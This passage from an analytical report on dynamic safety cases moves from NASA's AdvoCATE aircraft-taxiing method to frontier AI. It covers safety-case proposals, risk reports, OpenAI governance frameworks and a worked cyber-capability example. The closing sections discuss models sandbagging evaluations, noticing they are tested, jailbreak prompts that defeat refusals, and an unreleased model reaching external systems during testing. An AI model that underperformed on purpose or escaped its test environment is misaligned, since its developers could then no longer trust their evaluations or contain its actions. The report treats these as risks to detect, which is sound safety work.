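AdvoCATE has a preliminary version of this scheme. It imports data from simulations or sensors and lists the indicators in a table, coloured green if they meet their thresholds and red if they do not. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024), from another NASA Ames team, proposes linking the assurance case to the ground control system, which already monitors the vehicle remotely.

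The 2023 version of AdvoCATE also coloured the argument to show confidence. Engineers attach a condition to an item of evidence, such as `%x% != null for 3`, which holds if a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. Green means very high confidence, orange means uncertainty, and red means very low confidence or none. The tool passes these colours up the argument. Colouring leaves the reasoning visible, unlike the 2015 rule that deleted a branch.

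Suppose the claim that the aircraft will stay near the centreline rests on three others: the camera is working, the scene is familiar to the neural network, and the controller is responding. The top claim is green only if all three are green, and orange if some are orange but none is red. If the scene becomes unfamiliar and that claim turns red, the strict rule makes the top claim red too. The permissive rule makes it red only if none of the other claims is green, so if the other two are still green, the top claim has no colour. Denney and colleagues call these rules simple and list alternatives, but a tool would need a rule for this case before anyone relied on it. The strict rule seems the better choice here, because a working camera doesn't make up for a scene that the network cannot interpret.

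Colours show where a problem lies, and the 2023 talk also proposed rules for responding to it. These rules compare operational evidence about the threats and barriers with any change in the overall risk.

| Threats and barriers | Risk rises but stays within the target | Risk rises above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Both as expected or better | The design is incomplete | The design is unsafe; cease operation |
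| Threats more frequent, barriers weaker | Improve the barriers or accept the risk | Cease operation, reassess the risk and redesign |
| Threats as expected, some barriers weaker | Improve those barriers and reallocate the safety targets | Cease operation, reassess the risk and redesign |
| Threats more frequent, barriers as expected | Improve the barriers or accept the risk | Reassess the risk and redesign |

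If the estimated risk rises even though every threat and barrier looks fine, this suggests that the safety architecture is missing a cause. The method can therefore reveal hazards that nobody foresaw, but only after enough overruns or near-overruns have happened to raise the estimate.

In the taxiing example, the rules lead to different decisions depending on the target. After the first relaxation, the markings are invisible more often and the barrier is weaker. If the target is to stay in the "low" category, the operator may improve the barrier or accept the risk. If the target is one overrun in a million operations, or even one in 100,000, the operator must stop operating. A regulator would therefore need to set the target as a number before flights begin. Denney and Pai leave to future work how to determine which barriers an operator can safely relax and what to change in the system and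 its safety case.

### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Overruns are so rare that they produce very little data. An operator would need about three million taxi runs without an overrun to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million. Barrier failures are more common, but using them to estimate the probability of an overrun requires a model whose other figures may be guesses.

Denney and Pai acknowledge this concern and offer relative risk as a partial answer. If emergency braking is ten times as likely to fail as they assumed, the approved and updated probabilities are both ten times too low, and the risk ratio is still 1.49. The ratio can therefore show that an operation has become riskier even when the absolute figures are inaccurate, but a regulator first has to decide whether the original risk was acceptable, which the ratio cannot show.

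They also mention conservative Bayesian inference, which they have not yet tried. Engineers state only the few prior beliefs they can defend, rather than a full prior distribution, and the method uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with those beliefs. This would suit the taxiing example, where engineers who use Beta(24, 8) must assume that 32 tests are as representative as 32 real operations. But starting so pessimistically may mean that a great deal of trouble-free operation is needed to support any useful claim.

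The figures also look more precise than they are. After ten operations, the barrier's integrity is 0.714 on average, but anything from about 0.57 to 0.84 is plausible, including the original 0.75. AdvoCATE's prototype passes only the averages through the risk model, so it gives no margin of error for the risk ratio of 1.49. Denney and Pai plan to pass the uncertainty through as well, which would probably show that ten operations are too few to tell whether the risk has changed.

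Confidence scores for an argument are less well supported, since they usually start from expert judgement rather than counts. Diemert warns that people may trust a score of 0.826374 more than 0.8 merely because it has more digits. He also cites a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that nobody had empirically validated that any published method for calculating such scores was trustworthy, and that many gave unexpected results on counterexamples. Checking that a score changes when its inputs change is not enough to validate a method, because a bad method can pass that test.

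Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Diemert interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Thirteen viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively, while at most two had used such a method on a real system. One participant said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number." All 19 relied on some form of peer review, and 12 had also used explicit counter-arguments, which exposed about 25 previously unnoticed problems in one organisation. Diemert recruited the participants through his own professional network, so the exact proportions mean little, but it is still notable that so few had used these methods on real systems when researchers have studied them for almost two decades.

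The verbal grades that Diemert prefers come from Certus, a method and language in which engineers write their own rules for combining grades. A rule can also depend on live data, for example by lowering belief in a claim when an indicator passes 0.25. Using words discourages readers from mistaking belief for a failure rate. Certus still depends on numbers, however, because the software represents each grade as a mathematical function and someone has to choose thresholds such as 0.25.

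Diemert tested how Certus passes belief through an argument, how it responds to changed inputs, how much effort it takes, and what range of reasoning it can express. He then applied it to a dynamic assurance case for a prototype medical device. This is more testing than most rival methods have had, and it shows that engineers can use a verbal scale with changing evidence. It does not show whether using the scale would help them make better decisions about when to stop a system, and a prototype offers little chance to find out.

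Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Stefanakos (2024) put more weight on explaining what a loss of confidence means. Their York-led study, *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone*, combines continually updated confidence measures with explicit challenges to the safety argument. It connects a battery monitor to the argument in this way, so a low charge appears as a reason to doubt a particular claim. An operator can probably act on that more easily than on a risk ratio.

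In the York study, Ryan Conmy and colleagues give another reason for updating the case. Designing for the worst case can leave a system's resources underused, so they want assurance that adapts more readily to conditions. Denney and Pai warn that trading safety against performance during operation, as some forms of dynamic assurance do, can itself start practical drift. An operator who uses live data to justify smaller safety margins would therefore need to keep comparing the risk with the level the regulator originally approved.

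## What carries over to safety cases for frontier AI

The taxiing aircraft has one job, and its engineers can list most of the ways it might leave the runway. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones in use, so it has no fixed task. A safety case for such a model is an argument that it is safe enough to train further, or to release under stated conditions such as who can use it and with which safeguards.

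The usual argument for less capable models is inability, meaning that the model lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe even if someone tries to use it for that. The main evidence is a set of tests that the model fails. This argument can become outdated in several ways. Further training may supply the missing skill, and a new tool, such as a way to run code, may compensate for its absence. A wider release brings in users who try harder to misuse the model. People also find better ways of drawing out what a model can do, known as elicitation, and the old test results then understate its abilities even though the model hasn't changed.

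Developers who repeat the tests only after each big training run would miss some improvements to their models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs."

### The 2024 proposals and the York critique

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), began to collaborate on "sketches" of safety cases. AISI explained that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more capable than existing ones, and that arguments from inability would suffice only while models lacked the dangerous abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in their plans for more capable models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divided a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and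 the scope within which it holds. In a later AISI post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make a robust argument for the safety of a frontier AI system.

In March 2026, Habli, who co-wrote the 2015 proposal, returned to the subject with two York colleagues in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They argue that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" for something much narrower. As they describe it, a typical frontier case justifies only the decision to release a finished model, on the grounds that testing found nothing alarming. One of their main examples is a 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, which covers a set "deployment window". They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, not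 merely because it didn't crash in testing. The equivalent decisions for a model might include filtering weapons information out of its training data or reconsidering a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

They cite Denney, Pai and Habli for the statement that "safety cases are dynamic documents." They are responding directly to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that developers could turn safety arguments into hard standards. Doing so would lose the flexibility that led other industries to adopt safety cases.

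Their own example is a GSN argument under the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events it covers are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has different ones. The argument groups the controls for these events into development, deployment and post-deployment, and supports the goals at each stage with evidence.

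A separate example shows the reasoning behind the weapons branch. The training data contain relevant science, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" has to accept it or pay for more safeguards. An engineer who later learned that the refusals had failed could see which other controls remained in place.

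The example is more complete than an argument based on release tests, but it isn't yet a dynamic safety case. Its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. Feakins and colleagues include monitoring after release but don't describe rules for revising the argument when the monitoring finds something, which were the most distinctive part of the 2015 proposal.

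The charge of neglect is fair as a description of emphasis, but the field has not ignored updating. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps through a system's life, and Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes conditions for replacing it. The sketch leaves one buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and another for additional training, set at 10% of the computation used in pre-training. Once a model uses up these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case. However, the sketch concerns an imaginary model, and it replaces the whole case instead of reopening the claims that have lost support. Computation is also a rough proxy for new capabilities, since a small amount of well-chosen training may add a dangerous skill.

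The AISI post describes an "evolving safety case" that engineers consult during development. In another of its examples, someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) on social media, and the response team uses the safety case written at release to decide whether the safeguards are still good enough. In a dynamic safety case, the incident would also change the case itself by lowering confidence in the claim that the safeguards would hold.

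Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because it would split up a process whose parts affect one another. This objection seems weaker, since AdvoCATE also divides arguments into modules, and separate cases do little harm if someone maintains the links between them.

### Risk reports as an alternative

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI companies should be asked for safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt proposes that companies instead publish a report on the evidence for and against catastrophic risk. The report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that the evidence cannot rule out. Independent reviewers would comment on the report and on anything the company removed before publication.

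His main worry is how writing a safety case affects the researchers who write it. They have to argue that a model is safe when their employer wants that conclusion and very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to reach it. This resembles the confirmation bias that many people blame for the Nimrod safety case. The remedy also has a precedent there. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the Nimrod inquiry, recalled in a speech that his review had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

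The best argument for safety cases over risk reports is that they put the burden of proof on developers. Evidence about frontier models is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. If a company has to make a safety case, a lack of evidence means it has failed to justify going ahead, whereas readers of a risk report may take the same lack as "no compelling evidence of risk", which sounds like permission. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects them to produce bad safety cases and doubts that these would alarm anyone enough to stop a project. He would allow a safety case inside the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

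A reader of Redwood Research's blog replied that a new name for the document would hardly change what researchers write in it. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to the narrow kind of safety case that they also criticise. This is a good defence of safety cases done well, but it does not address Greenblatt's prediction about what companies will produce under commercial pressure.

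One commenter on Greenblatt's post added that companies will probably tie safety cases to new model releases, whereas a risk report could appear at any time. A dynamic safety case would largely remove that difference. It would do less to reduce the pressure on authors, who would also choose the variables and thresholds.

### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's recent documents include several pieces that a dynamic safety case needs. The 2025 framework introduced Safeguards Reports alongside its reports on capabilities, and committed the company to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerged. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI also records a justification when it accepts a model's risk, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold." Recording these conditions is close to the identify stage of the 2015 cycle.

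The same framework lists reasons to update a Model Report, the document that records a model's risk assessment, for models subject to the EU's AI Act. They include further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The exception for a planned release could leave an outdated report in place for a model people still use. Deciding whether a change is material also takes much more judgement than checking an indicator that allows two failures in ten operations.

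In September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

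The guidelines address some of Greenblatt's concerns. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. A new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. These rules act on the system itself, unlike the update rules published in 2015. How well they work will depend on whether senior staff use their vetoes when a delay is expensive.

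OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, follows a model from research to deployment among staff and then to external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Before releasing its most capable models, it re-examines alerts from staff use, and after release it investigates misuse. This process is much closer to the whole-life approach that Feakins and colleagues want than a single decision at release would be.

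None of these OpenAI documents is a safety case for a named model. They state triggers for updating reports and pausing training, but an outsider cannot look up a claim about a particular model and see which measurement would reopen it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch does attach triggers to a safety case, but no developer has to act on it.

### A worked example: help with cyberattacks

The example below applies the 2015 cycle to the claim that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. The example is original to this report, and its figures are invented.

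"Serious help" needs a definition before anyone can test for it. A reasonable choice is the second of three cyber tiers in OpenAI's governance framework, which a model reaches by giving small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Suppose a developer writes 50 private attack tasks, and experts agree to re-examine the claim if the model ever solves more than 15% of them. Before release, the model solves four, or 8%.

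To identify what to monitor, the developer asks what could make the claim false and chooses an assurance variable for each answer:

| Source of doubt | Assurance variable | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Highest score anyone has obtained on the 50 tasks | Above 15% |
| Further training | Changes to the model since the last test | Any change |
| New tools | Tools available to users but absent from the last test | Any new tool |
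| New users | Confirmed cases of serious help with a real attack | One case |

To monitor these variables, the developer repeats the tests monthly and after each change to the model or its tools. It pays outside testers to look for better elicitation methods, and staff review conversations that automated filters flag as possible attacks.

Three months after release, a tester builds software that lets the model plan, check its work and try again. With this help it solves nine tasks, or 18%. At the analyse stage, the method from the taxiing example would add the new counts to the old ones:

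`(4 + 9) / (50 + 50) = 13%`

The pooled score is below the trigger, so the developer would do nothing. Pooling made sense for the aircraft's barrier because engineers treated every result as a sample of the same underlying reliability. Here the earlier score came from a weaker elicitation method, and attackers will use the stronger one. The highest score should therefore replace the earlier score. OpenAI's governance framework supports this by treating a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. With only 50 tasks, some of the rise may be luck, but a false alarm would lead to nothing more than another round of tests.

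The developer responds by marking the claim as unsupported and limiting cybersecurity work to vetted users while testers repeat the measurement. If the result stands, the argument from inability no longer holds and the case needs a different one. For more capable systems, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that safeguards keep attackers from using the ability. A company can impose such limits quickly on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so an open release needs a much wider safety margin from the start.

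Claims of inability can lapse quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, that level covers unprecedented routes to severe harm and requires safeguards even during development. The evidence came soon after an unreleased model had reached external systems during cyber testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. As a new model, Astra would have needed a new safety case anyway, but a developer that had planned to argue inability would have had little time to prepare another argument.

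### Where the aircraft method fails

The example gives the developer a reason to act, but it cannot give a probability of catastrophe comparable to the aircraft's probability of an overrun. Aviation has a natural unit of exposure, the taxi operation, and a regulator can set a target level of safety per operation. Developers have no agreed equivalent. Conversations range from a request for a recipe to a week of autonomous programming, and a single bad one may matter more than a very large number of harmless ones.

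The harm counted also varies. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets the unacceptable risk at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's governance framework counts a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. If a developer applied the first figure to a model that handles a billion conversations a day, the limit would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per conversation, and it would halve whenever use doubled. To be 95% confident of meeting the yearly limit from a clean record alone, the developer would need about 30 million years without such an event.

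Feakins and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They turn to the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the risk owner can stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if the severity really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues also note that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

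Counting barrier failures, as in the taxiing example, is much less informative for AI safeguards, because attempts to defeat them are not independent trials. Suppose a model refuses 100,000 requests for help with an attack, and then someone finds a prompt that works and posts it online. A thousand people copy it successfully. The safeguard has failed in 1,001 of 101,001 attempts, or about 1% of the time, but anyone who has read the post can now defeat it nearly every time. The developer should instead count distinct methods of defeating the safeguard and, once someone finds a reusable one, treat the safeguard as broken until it is fixed.

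The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when tested. The AISI post lists as an open question whether future models could "sandbag", meaning deliberately underperform in evaluations, which a runway camera cannot do. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes models that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed. If a model hid its skill at cyberattacks, every monthly test in the example would return four tasks out of 50, and each result would seem to strengthen the false claim. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would all share the same error.

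OpenAI's training guidelines call for tracking whether models notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. According to 日本時事新聞, the company also assesses how easy its models are to monitor, because a model that writes out an intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Both measures could serve as assurance variables. If a model's written reasoning became less revealing, confidence in every claim based on its test scores should fall somewhat, even if the scores had not changed.
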